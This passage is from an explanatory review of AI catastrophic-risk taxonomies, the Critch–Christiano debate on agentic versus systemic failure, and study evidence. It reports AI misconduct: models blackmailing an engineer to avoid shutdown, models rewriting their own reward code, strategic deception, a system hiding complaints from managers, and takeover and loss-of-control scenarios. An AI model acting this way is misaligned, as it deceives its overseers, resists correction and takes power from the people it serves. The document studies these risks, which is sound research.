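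| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference, such as pollution or misinformation as a side effect of seeking profit |
| Are they acting for a government? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation (if yes, type 6: state weaponisation) |

Types 2 to 6 depend on what the creators expected or intended, which only makes sense if the creators can be treated as one group. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for assuming this. But several companies may build systems for different purposes, and the harm may come from the combination. Critch and Russell added type 1 to cover these cases.

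In one story for type 1, an algorithm predicts from public and purchasable information whether someone is likely to be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to reject applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same predictions to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the algorithm then rates those people as even more likely to be arrested. Regulators struggle to ban the tool because it relies on information anyone can get. The scientists, the employers and the police have all contributed, but none of them is uniquely accountable.

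The tree contains no question about the AI's own goals. If a superintelligent system killed everyone, the disaster would be type 3 if its creators had thought the system was safe, and type 4 ("wilful indifference") if they had expected a substantial risk and gone ahead. In 2023, leading AI executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies would struggle to claim after such a disaster that they had expected no substantial risk, so type 4 would probably apply however hard they had tried to make the system safe. The name is harsh for a company that tried hard, and type 4 could group careful companies with reckless ones.

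### Sources of harm

Other taxonomies are short lists of where harm comes from. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) divide catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Such lists are easy to use but assume that each harm has one main source. Suppose a company racing its rivals cuts its safety tests short and fails to notice that its new model has dangerous goals. On the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, this falls under AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The list can't show which factor mattered most, or whether removing one would have prevented the harm. The headings can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* treats loss of control as a malfunction,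 but a system that took over would be pursuing its own goals very effectively.

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for the safety of highly capable AI sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The categories differ mainly in who, if anyone, means to do something wrong. In misuse, a user directs the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without realising it. A risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented it, which is similar to the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed.

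This list covers the human and institutional failures that DeepMind excluded in 2022. But the plan concentrates on technical defences against misuse and misalignment, so listing structural risks doesn't mean the company has a remedy for them.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks drawn from many published frameworks. It records whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. It also sorts risks by subject, and one subdomain covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals or values. A user can therefore look up conflicting goals and find both deliberate and unintended harms. The number of entries on a risk reflects how much people have written about it, which may have little to do with how likely it is.

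### Several dimensions at once

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, considers the usual categories fairly subjective and describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- Competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want, or fails at something they do want.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from people, AI or both.
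- Polarity: whether it involves a single agent or many.
- Linearity: whether events follow a simple chain, or involve feedback and cascading failures.
- Reach: whether the harm falls mainly on those involved or on outsiders.
- Order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

The scheme separates sudden from gradual loss of control, which a shorter list might combine. In the sudden kind, one capable AI takes actions that lead directly to disaster. The gradual kind is unintentional, involves many agents and follows a non-linear path. Chin links these features to remedies. For example, a company worried about deliberate harm might check its customers' identities, while a regulator worried about risks from many agents might map how they interact.

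Chin also traces a pathway for each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence, but avoids calling this "threat modelling" because the phrase implies that somebody is making a threat. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, which creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, which displaces human labour until people lose their autonomy. Society wants generally capable AI, so this hazard is hard to remove. Most of the effort to reduce the risk therefore has to go into managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

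Even with the extra detail, classifying a risk takes judgement. Chin describes competency and order as variable when discussing gradual loss of control, but lists the AI as competent and the effects as first-order in the summary table. The discrepancy matters because incompetent systems might also erode human control if institutions relied on them too much. Chin also says the harm stays with those directly involved, which is doubtful if the people who suffer most are those the automated economy no longer employs or sells to. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, that each pathway is one scenario among many, and that the scheme gives no probabilities.

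In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki separate AI-driven risk, where a system's own decisions contribute substantially to the harm, from AI-enabled risk, where the system helps a person do harm. They call risk sociotechnical when it arises from interactions among people, institutions and machines. These categories overlap, as do the paper's four pathways: autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment.

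They also distinguish existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as a slow and permanent loss of human influence. If C is the catastrophe, E is any of the permanent outcomes they consider, and Q is the probability of avoiding all of those outcomes once C has happened, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose P(C) is 10 per cent and Q is 80 per cent. Catastrophes then contribute 2 per cent to the total. If gradual loss of influence contributes another 3 per cent, the total is 5 per cent, and an analyst who looked only for catastrophes would miss more than half of it. These numbers are invented, and the Sienickis offer no estimates.

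The formula also shows that Q can fall while the world gets safer. In the example, 8 of the 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk are recoverable and 2 are not. If a new safeguard cuts the recoverable part to 4 points and the unrecoverable part to 1.5, total risk falls to 5.5 points and Q falls from 80 to about 73 per cent. The identity holds whatever the causes are, so people can use it to organise an argument about AI risk, but it can't show that any pathway is real.

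### One scenario in every taxonomy

In Critch's production web scenario, an automated economy comes to sustain itself and uses up the land and water that people need. Nobody plans this, and the companies' software pursues roughly the kind of growth its developers trained it to pursue.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Where the automated economy belongs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2022) | Technical cause and path to catastrophe | Specification gaming, through the interaction of multiple systems |
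| Critch and Russell | Accountability of the creators | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of the danger | Mainly an AI race, with rogue AIs if the companies' systems resist control |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Entity, intent and timing, plus subject | Unintentional and after deployment; the entity may be human or AI, and conflicting goals is a possible subject |
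| Google DeepMind (2025) | Who, if anyone, means to do wrong | Structural risk |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Type of source | Systemic risk |
| Chin | Seven dimensions and a pathway | Gradual loss of control: unintentional, many agents, non-linear |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Where agency lies, pathway and outcome | Sociotechnical risk, through competitive deployment and gradual loss of agency |

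Critch and Russell placed the production web themselves, as did Google DeepMind, and Chin uses a similar transition to an AI-dominated economy to illustrate gradual loss of control. The other placements follow from each scheme's categories, and some are debatable. For example, the automated economy might count as misalignment in Google DeepMind's 2025 scheme if the companies' systems knew that their developers would object.

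### An AI's fault, a developer's or nobody's

DeepMind's 2022 grid requires a technical cause for each threat model, so the disaster looks like a fault in the AI systems. An engineer who reads it that way will try to improve the rewards. The 2025 scheme classifies the same events as structural, which suggests that no particular system or person is to blame and that industry-wide rules would help more.

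Critch and Russell's classification depends on who built the software and what they expected it to do. If researchers published an algorithm and hundreds of firms adapted it, no unified group is accountable and the case is type 1. If one company supplied every firm with the same management software and expected no substantial risk, the case is type 3. If an internal report warned that the software might neglect human needs and the company's directors sold it anyway, the case is type 4. People lose the same land and water in all three cases, and the software may behave identically.

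Regulators can give people duties to prevent type 1 harms even when they could not fairly assign blame afterwards. Critch and Russell compare AI with food. Small amounts of lead in many meals can slowly damage mental health, although no single meal does noticeable harm. It may be impossible to say which producer injured a particular person, but the US Food and Drug Administration can require producers to test what they sell.

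In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts assign the main responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They consider users and the public the most vulnerable. This is an opinion about who should act, and it could be correct even if nobody is to blame for the automated economy. There is also an incentive problem, since those best placed to prevent the harm may not be those who suffer it.

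### Dropping the line between misuse and misalignment

Most of the lists above separate misuse from misalignment, though the names vary. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argued, in what he called a provocation, that researchers should perhaps stop drawing this distinction. When an AI is a tool, people can easily tell a user who does harm with it from a system that does harm by itself. But misusing an AI agent will mostly mean telling it to do something on its own, and its behaviour could then look much like that of an agent that had chosen the same aim without being asked.

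Ngo also thinks much of the technical work on misalignment and misuse is the same. Monitoring an AI for misalignment takes much of the same equipment as monitoring its users for misuse. A deceptive model that waits for the right moment to change its behaviour resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted. A secret message from one AI that makes another misbehave resembles a jailbreak, an input a person writes to get around a model's safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan gives this view some support, since it uses monitoring and access restrictions against both risks.

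On governance, Ngo argues that the distinction obscures the more important question of who has the AI. People often worry that terrorists might build biological weapons with freely available models, which is a reason to restrict those models. But states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and they would have powerful AI anyway. Someone who worried mainly about states might want more open models, to help everyone else defend themselves. The problem of misalignment also varies with who has the AI. A misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one that runs throughout a major military.

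Ngo proposed studying "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately. A coalition could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation, and outsiders would usually not need to know whether its people or its AI systems were in charge. Ngo also had a political reason. People who fear small groups tend to worry about AI spreading too widely, while those who fear large ones worry about it becoming too concentrated. He suspected that this difference could split AI safety along party lines in the United States, and he wanted a way to take both fears seriously.

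The Sienickis give a reason to keep the distinction between misuse and misalignment, though they were not replying to Ngo. Misuse can occur when a system follows its instructions perfectly, so making it more obedient would not help and could make the harm worse. A misaligned system, by contrast, might lack reliable obedience. They warn that combining the two would obscure differences in their causes and in the chances to intervene. For example, limiting how much a system can do by itself may contain a misaligned AI but still let a malicious user get useful advice.

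The response to an incident would also differ. If a company finds that a customer used its model to plan an attack, it can close the account and call the police. If the model devised the plan itself, every copy is suspect, and the company may have to withdraw it from customers who have done nothing wrong. Ngo's argument is strongest for monitoring, where an investigator sees dangerous behaviour before knowing who started it. The distinction is more useful for deciding how to train a system or what to do after it has caused harm.

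The automated economy is also hard to classify under Ngo's alternative. Its companies might obey every law and gain power only by selling good products cheaply, so no group would be trying to seize power illegitimately. A regulator looking only for misaligned coalitions would have no reason to investigate these companies.

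## What divides those who see agentic conflict from those who see systemic failure?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch explains the production web disaster both by what each company did and by the competition between them.

The two sides expect different results from the same action, so they disagree about more than wording. If engineers could make every AI system serve its owner faithfully, someone who sees agentic conflict would expect that to remove most of the danger, while someone who sees systemic failure would expect companies to go on competing much as before. Critch and Christiano argued about almost exactly this case in 2021.

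### Could every company's AI be aligned?

Soon after Critch published his post on 31 March 2021, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected in the comments that the systems it described were simply misaligned with their owners. Christiano had the same reaction and asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would aim to maximise production.

He accepted that an aligned company might automate completely, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as they did. But he couldn't see at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. It should also be willing to explain the danger to its board, because the outcome would be a disaster for everyone the company served.

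Critch replied with a story about an automated chief executive. At first, it meets the board regularly, and the directors correct decisions they dislike. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to act without consulting them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway because other companies are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop. Critch considered this system highly, though not perfectly, aligned because it was following the board's instructions.

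Christiano thought it was a central example of misalignment. In his view, a system is misaligned if it keeps people happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want, or if it takes their property and won't give it back when they ask.

Part of this divide is about wording. Christiano used "aligned" as a yes-or-no term, whereas Critch meant a matter of degree and thought it unsafe to treat "very nearly aligned" as "aligned". Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The calculation is correct, but it describes small errors that build up without anyone correcting them, and the two men disagreed about whether people could correct them.

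Another reader suggested that the disagreement might rest on a factual question about how hard the meetings would be. If a small team could check and correct the system in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and the boards gave up an easy safeguard for speed. If checking it took a large part of the effort of training it, Christiano's description fits better. The reader guessed that Christiano expected checks to become much harder as systems improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market.

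### How much would it cost to look after people?

Critch also argued that companies that aim only to acquire more resources tend to beat those with any other aim. Christiano thought the advantage was far too small to matter. He estimated that if the average owner reinvested 99 per cent of their income, an owner who reinvested 95 per cent and spent the rest on people would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, that owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so the loss is closer to a third and Christiano's point is slightly stronger.

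The calculation assumes that looking after people only means saving a little less. But in Critch's example of the chief executive, a company that pauses for meetings might lose a whole contract to a faster rival, so small differences in speed could matter more than small differences in saving.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A cares mainly about efficiency, and its automated companies make A richer. B copies those companies to keep up. Each change is too small to make the leaders of A and B negotiate, and eventually the efficiency-focused groups in both cultures dominate the cultures they belong to.

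Christiano asked why these groups would cooperate with each other better than the two cultures did. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese manufacturers would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should select against such generosity. Critch answered that automated companies might be quicker to find mutually beneficial deals, such as charging each other lower prices. Christiano wanted a concrete case of cooperation that would let the companies overwhelm the people they worked for, but never got one that satisfied him.

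Carl Shulman, another researcher on existential risk, doubted that governments would let any of this happen. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers already regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they themselves were going to die. A handful of governments could then agree on a slowdown, afford its cost and force it on everyone else.

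Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that this kind of race between two or more cultures would cause extinction this century. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. Shulman allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. In his view, aligning each system reasonably well with its own user would remove most of the risk.

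Another commenter offered a case in which neither side knowingly takes such a risk. Two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, the governments agree, and a war follows too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shulman replied that he would expect any AI good enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons to forecast that danger fairly well. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might assume a system that excelled at other tasks was also good at this one.

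Coordination can fail even when every AI serves its principal. The two banks that dropped human review are a small example, and Christiano agreed that an aligned system doesn't automatically bargain successfully. But he and Shulman doubted that such a failure could continue until extinction while everyone involved was getting honest advice.

### Two failures in the same story

Rohin Shah reviewed Critch's post in his *Alignment Newsletter*, together with a similar story by Christiano that presents the disaster as an alignment failure. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that each story needed failures of both alignment and coordination. They thought the stories would no longer be very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe.

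In the table below, alignment is solved if AI systems reliably do what their principals want. Coordination is solved if companies and governments can make and enforce agreements about how to use AI.

| | Coordination solved | Coordination not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | None of these writers expects catastrophe | Critch and Kulveit's group see a serious risk; Christiano and Shulman think most of the risk is gone |
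| Alignment not solved | Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe unless the agreement is not to build superintelligence | The production web and both of Christiano's scenarios belong here |

The main dispute is over the top right cell, partly because Critch and Christiano define "solved" differently. Critch's automated chief executive would be in the top row by his own definition but in the bottom row by Christiano's.

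Alignment and coordination also affect each other. Kosoy pointed out that people with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate well, so solving alignment might do much to solve coordination. But this would work only if people get aligned AI before competition has done irreversible damage. Coordination could also help with alignment, since companies that agreed to slow down would have more time to align their systems.

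### How the slow stories end

Shulman raised a related objection in 2019, in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He thought Christiano's wording led readers to believe that no robot army would ever seize control. A Vox article read one scenario as describing human irrelevance rather than extinction, and read "influence" as persuasion. Shulman replied that AI systems would end up controlling military force that people could not overcome, even if events began gradually.

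Christiano accepted much of this and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. He still preferred not to emphasise robot armies, because he thought failure would probably come before machines could defeat a united humanity, and there were easier ways for people to lose than in a clear-cut war.

In his measurement scenario, by contrast, developers could train a system to take actions whose results look acceptable to people on video, and he expected this to stop it from killing anyone for some time. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to follow. Even in this scenario, he expected a robot takeover to follow, possibly within about a year. He had written about the period before the takeover because it was people's last chance to act.

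Shulman doubted that this middle period would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who could no longer do that would go on to lose nearly everything. He could also imagine a mixed outcome in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control.

Critch's post supports Shulman's point about how slow stories end. In every version of the production web, people can't shut the companies down, partly because their facilities are too well defended. In the fastest version, lethal drones are used to pressure some heads of state into giving up their nuclear weapons. In these stories, people lose control through systemic failure and face agentic conflict if they try to take it back. Not every account follows this pattern. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss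 of control that people might never resist, and in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, society can collapse without any AI taking charge.

### Does an AI have to deceive people on purpose?

In 2022, DeepMind researchers judged that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would most likely come from a system that hides its aims and seeks power. One commenter asked why the story needed so many steps. Training AI systems on human ratings already rewards them for misleading the raters, and a system could learn to do this without planning anything. The commenter thought Christiano's measurement scenario was more likely because it made fewer assumptions.

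One of the DeepMind researchers, giving a personal view, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone prevent it. A detail is worth adding if the story still covers much of the probability and the detail suggests what to do. The researcher guessed that if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, the odds were about 20 to 1 (about 95 per cent) that explicit deception was involved. If a system knows that its designers wouldn't want what it is doing, researchers can look for ways to extract that knowledge.

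The commenter thought "explicit deception" was the wrong criterion. People often mislead others by first misleading themselves, and without thinking about it they behave better when someone is watching. A trained system might have similar habits, so researchers who searched it for thoughts about deceiving people might find none. The DeepMind researcher then proposed a weaker test, whether the system ever computes a reason why the deceptive action is better. The commenter replied that a system might never consider the honest action, though neither of them thought this was central.

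Someone else asked whether deception alone would cause an existential catastrophe. A chatbot that misled everyone it spoke to would harm some of them, but without a larger aim the harm might stop there. The commenter answered that companies would use AI to run much of the economy because it was profitable. Systems that deceived people in ways that gained power would tend to make more money, so companies would keep them, just as markets favour profitable firms. In this account, AI systems gain power through market selection rather than through a plan inside the AI, as in DeepMind's account.

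The 20-to-1 estimate is one researcher's guess, and it doesn't cover catastrophes that can happen without misalignment. But the exchange is about facts as well as wording, because a method that detects deliberate lies might work on DeepMind's system and fail on the commenter's.

### Attempts to combine the two descriptions

Some critics of AI companies see talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms such as job losses and misinformation. Kasirzadeh thinks her accumulative hypothesis could reconcile them with people who worry about existential risk, because present harms could be early steps towards a catastrophe. This gives both groups a reason to work on some of the same problems. They could still disagree about how to divide money and attention, since a serious present harm may add very little to the risk of collapse.

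In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) try to explain agentic behaviour by a systemic cause. Researchers have reported that language models sometimes deceive or blackmail people in simulated tests. Sornette and colleagues argue that the models learned this from the record of human dealings, which includes threats, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts as well as ordinary kindness. They see blackmail as an extreme form of bargaining, in which one side has nearly all the power and offers its silence in exchange for what it wants.

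They draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who described four basic kinds of human relationship: sharing as members of a group, deferring to authority, taking equal turns, and trading at a price. In everyday use, language models mostly reproduce the cooperative patterns. When a test threatens to shut a model down and gives it someone's secrets, it may shift to the patterns of command and trade. On this view, training on human ratings makes coercive patterns less prominent but doesn't remove them.

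Sornette and colleagues conclude that the main risk from advanced AI is that it will amplify human power and human contradictions, and remove the delays that have so far given people time to recover from their mistakes. They recommend looking at incentives and where companies deploy AI, as well as the models themselves.

Their argument gives a good reason not to assume that a threatening AI must have strange goals of its own. But a system that imitates a blackmailer can do the same harm as one that worked out blackmail for itself. The argument also leaves open whether imitation is the right explanation. A model might coerce people because coercion is common in its training text, because coercion helps with almost any task, or both. Researchers could test the first explanation by changing the text and the second by changing the task, then seeing whether the threats stop.

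### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of both views in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do it. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before they gained much from electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators.

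They also separate what a system can do from how much power people give it. A paperclip maximiser would need control of factories and weapons, and they doubt that anyone would hand these over to a system that had not shown good sense in less important work. They expect people to stay in charge and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They treat races between companies as a familiar problem that varies by industry and that regulators can manage.

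Narayanan and Kapoor take some systemic harms seriously, including inequality, loss of trust and concentration of power. They oppose policies that would restrict advanced AI to a few companies or governments, because they think this would make society more fragile. They prefer to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, regardless of who has the technology.

Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, reply that AI spreads more easily than electricity did. People can use a chatbot at work on the day a company releases it, without new buildings and sometimes without permission. AI might also speed up AI research inside the companies that build it, where slow adoption by hospitals and banks would make little difference.

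In Christiano's influence scenario, a system seeking power could earn a good record, which is a problem for the argument that organisations will trust only systems that have one. Slow adoption also gives less protection against gradual disempowerment, which could take decades anyway. Even if supervising AI becomes a common job, competing firms like the two banks may each have a reason not to pay for it.

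Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Critch, Christiano and Kulveit's group mostly assume people will hand over a great deal of authority to AI before they know how to get it back. If people don't do that, alignment failure and competition are both less likely to become irreversible.

### What people are disagreeing about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where opposing arguments about AI risk diverge. They used language models to break down each guest's argument into premises across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. A premise could be a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers.

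They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, and the models classified 82 per cent of the pairs as contradictory. For these pairs, the models identified the incompatible claims and the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
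|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

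For about three-quarters of the conclusions in the study, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker left unsaid. The models may have missed some unspoken values or filled the gaps wrongly. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196 of them. That is reassuring about the extraction, but the speakers were podcast guests, who aren't a representative sample of people who study AI risk.

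Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, whereas Critch and Christiano are both worried about AI. Their study therefore doesn't measure how much people who see agentic conflict disagree with people who see systemic failure. The pessimists on the podcast described both kinds of risk. Fourteen arguments from 12 speakers involved a misaligned superintelligence with no place for people in its goals, and 11 involved technology outpacing human oversight.

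The 2021 exchange between Critch and Christiano involves three kinds of question. One is whether the automated chief executive counts as aligned, which is partly a matter of definition, and more evidence wouldn't settle it. Another is whether a company gains much by neglecting people, which is a question of cause and effect. The third is a forecast about whether governments would agree to stop a race in time. Critch and Christiano could adopt the same definition of alignment and still disagree about the other two questions.

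### What depends on the choice

In 2021, the practical disagreement was about what new researchers should study. Critch wanted more of them to work on bargaining, fairness and transparency among many AI systems. He reasoned that large companies already want their systems to do what they are told, and said he would change his mind if those companies stopped trying to achieve this. Christiano replied that in Critch's own story the companies try and fail. He supported work on coordination, but thought studying how existing people and institutions cooperate was generally more valuable than technical research on groups of AI systems. Shulman added that aligned AI could do that technical research later, while people would have to solve the more important coordination problems themselves during AI development.

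Knowing that a catastrophe requires both alignment and coordination to fail doesn't tell us which to work on. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that alignment fails and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that coordination fails too. The risk is 20 per cent, and halving either number reduces it to 10. The better choice depends on which number is easier to halve. Shah leaned towards alignment for technical researchers, but thought that which topic a person found more interesting probably mattered more.

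The descriptions also affect whom people hold responsible. If an AI system resists its owner, investigators will naturally look at the company that trained it. They may look instead at regulators or the whole industry if every company cut back its checks because the others did. Both descriptions apply to an example from the research group AI Impacts, quoted in Critch's post. A man called Bob lets an AI shape the future according to its own values in return for a thriving business. The bad outcome requires both Bob's misuse of the technology and the AI's misalignment. Whoever made the AI, and whoever left such a decision to Bob, may also be to blame.

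The two groups also disagree about which remedy should come first. Someone who expects agentic conflict would want developers to show that a system has no dangerous goals before they give it much power. Someone who expects systemic failure would start with rules that stop companies from gaining by removing human checks. Critch expects companies to release a system once it is reliable enough to benefit its own users, which may be well before it is safe for everyone else. If he is right, safety tests that companies set for themselves won't be enough, however good the alignment research is.

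Some remedies help with both agentic conflict and systemic failure. Critch recommends learning from what sociologists call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. Their routines keep working when staff change, so they too are robust and don't depend on particular agents. An independent inspector with the power to halt a system could catch a dangerous goal and stop a company from gaining an advantage by skipping its checks.

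### Evidence that would favour each description

One test would be how often owners ask their AI systems to stop or give back control, and whether the systems comply. If the systems comply even when refusing would help them with their task, but owners rarely ask because the delay would put them behind competitors, that favours systemic failure. Evidence that systems hide what they are doing or resist correction even where there are no competitors would favour agentic conflict.

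Researchers could also change the AI systems while keeping the market the same. Critch's model predicts that companies will keep reducing human control even if they switch to systems with quite different training. If the harm occurs with particular systems across different markets, those systems' goals are probably an important cause. Measuring how long people take to check AI decisions, and how much business a company loses in the meantime, would help settle whether checks are becoming harder or are just too slow.

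If rival governments receive a credible warning and then make and keep an agreement, Shulman's confidence in his forecast will look justified. If each says it would like to slow down and none does, Critch's worry will look better founded. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if important institutions adopted AI slowly and the people supervising it kept enough authority to correct its mistakes.

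Some evidence would fit both agentic conflict and systemic failure. Suppose a sales system learns to hide complaints from its managers, and companies that use it grow faster than those that don't. The hiding is a fault in the system, but competition is spreading it. Investigators could check whether the system still hides complaints when it no longer benefits from doing so, and whether companies would stop using it if they knew about the hiding.

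## What does the evidence from current systems and institutions support?

Researchers can experiment on a single AI system much more easily than on an economy, so most of the evidence bears on agentic conflict. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of AI systems for their 2026 review, in which they called loss of control "weakly plausible". They looked for eight properties that, according to published threat models, an AI would need to escape human control by seeking power. Three of the reviewers separately judged whether each test measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote.

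A study that failed on any of these questions counted as speculative. Of the others, those that did well on at least two counted as strong evidence and the rest as weak evidence. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments.

| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning without help) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
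| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (specification gaming) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when people are testing it) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

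The verdicts describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. A property could be common in real systems and still be rated weakly plausible because nobody had tested for it well. No study provided strong evidence that its result would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues think this weakness may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI can copy itself and escape would be reckless.

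In one of the reward hacking studies, from 2024, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote the code that determined their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1 per cent of trials, but further training didn't eliminate it. The study shows that a model can go from minor cheating to tampering with its reward, but a developer would not normally train a model on tasks chosen because they are easy to cheat at.

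The verdicts also depend on how strict the reviewers are. Stricter standards would leave only strategic deception weakly plausible, while more generous ones would make both agency and strategic deception highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, which probably over-represents striking results, and they stopped searching in August 2025. They also left out cases in which people hand decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee those decisions, so the review provides no evidence about gradual disempowerment.

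### Blackmail tests and later models

The best-known experiments in the review are Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment", which covered 16 models from across the industry. The researchers put each model to work in a fictional organisation and gave it a reason to act against the people there. In one scenario, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs.

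That figure doesn't measure how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone. The scenario made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so a model that simply looked for a solution would find blackmail. Some models reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than about their own survival, and others may have been role-playing in what looked like a story.

Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic achieved this, and its results give some reason for caution. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations similar to the test. This reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over blackmail and two other scenarios. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving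 well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Although the AI never faced temptation itself in these conversations, they worked as well as the best training data that imitated the test, with about 1/28 as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

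Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on situations similar to the blackmail test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the later 4.6 models. A perfect score on a well-known test may therefore mean only that the developer has fixed the behaviour in that test.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one simulation, an AI agent works on a research project at an AI company. The team plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent, but the project leader has overruled the objection. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

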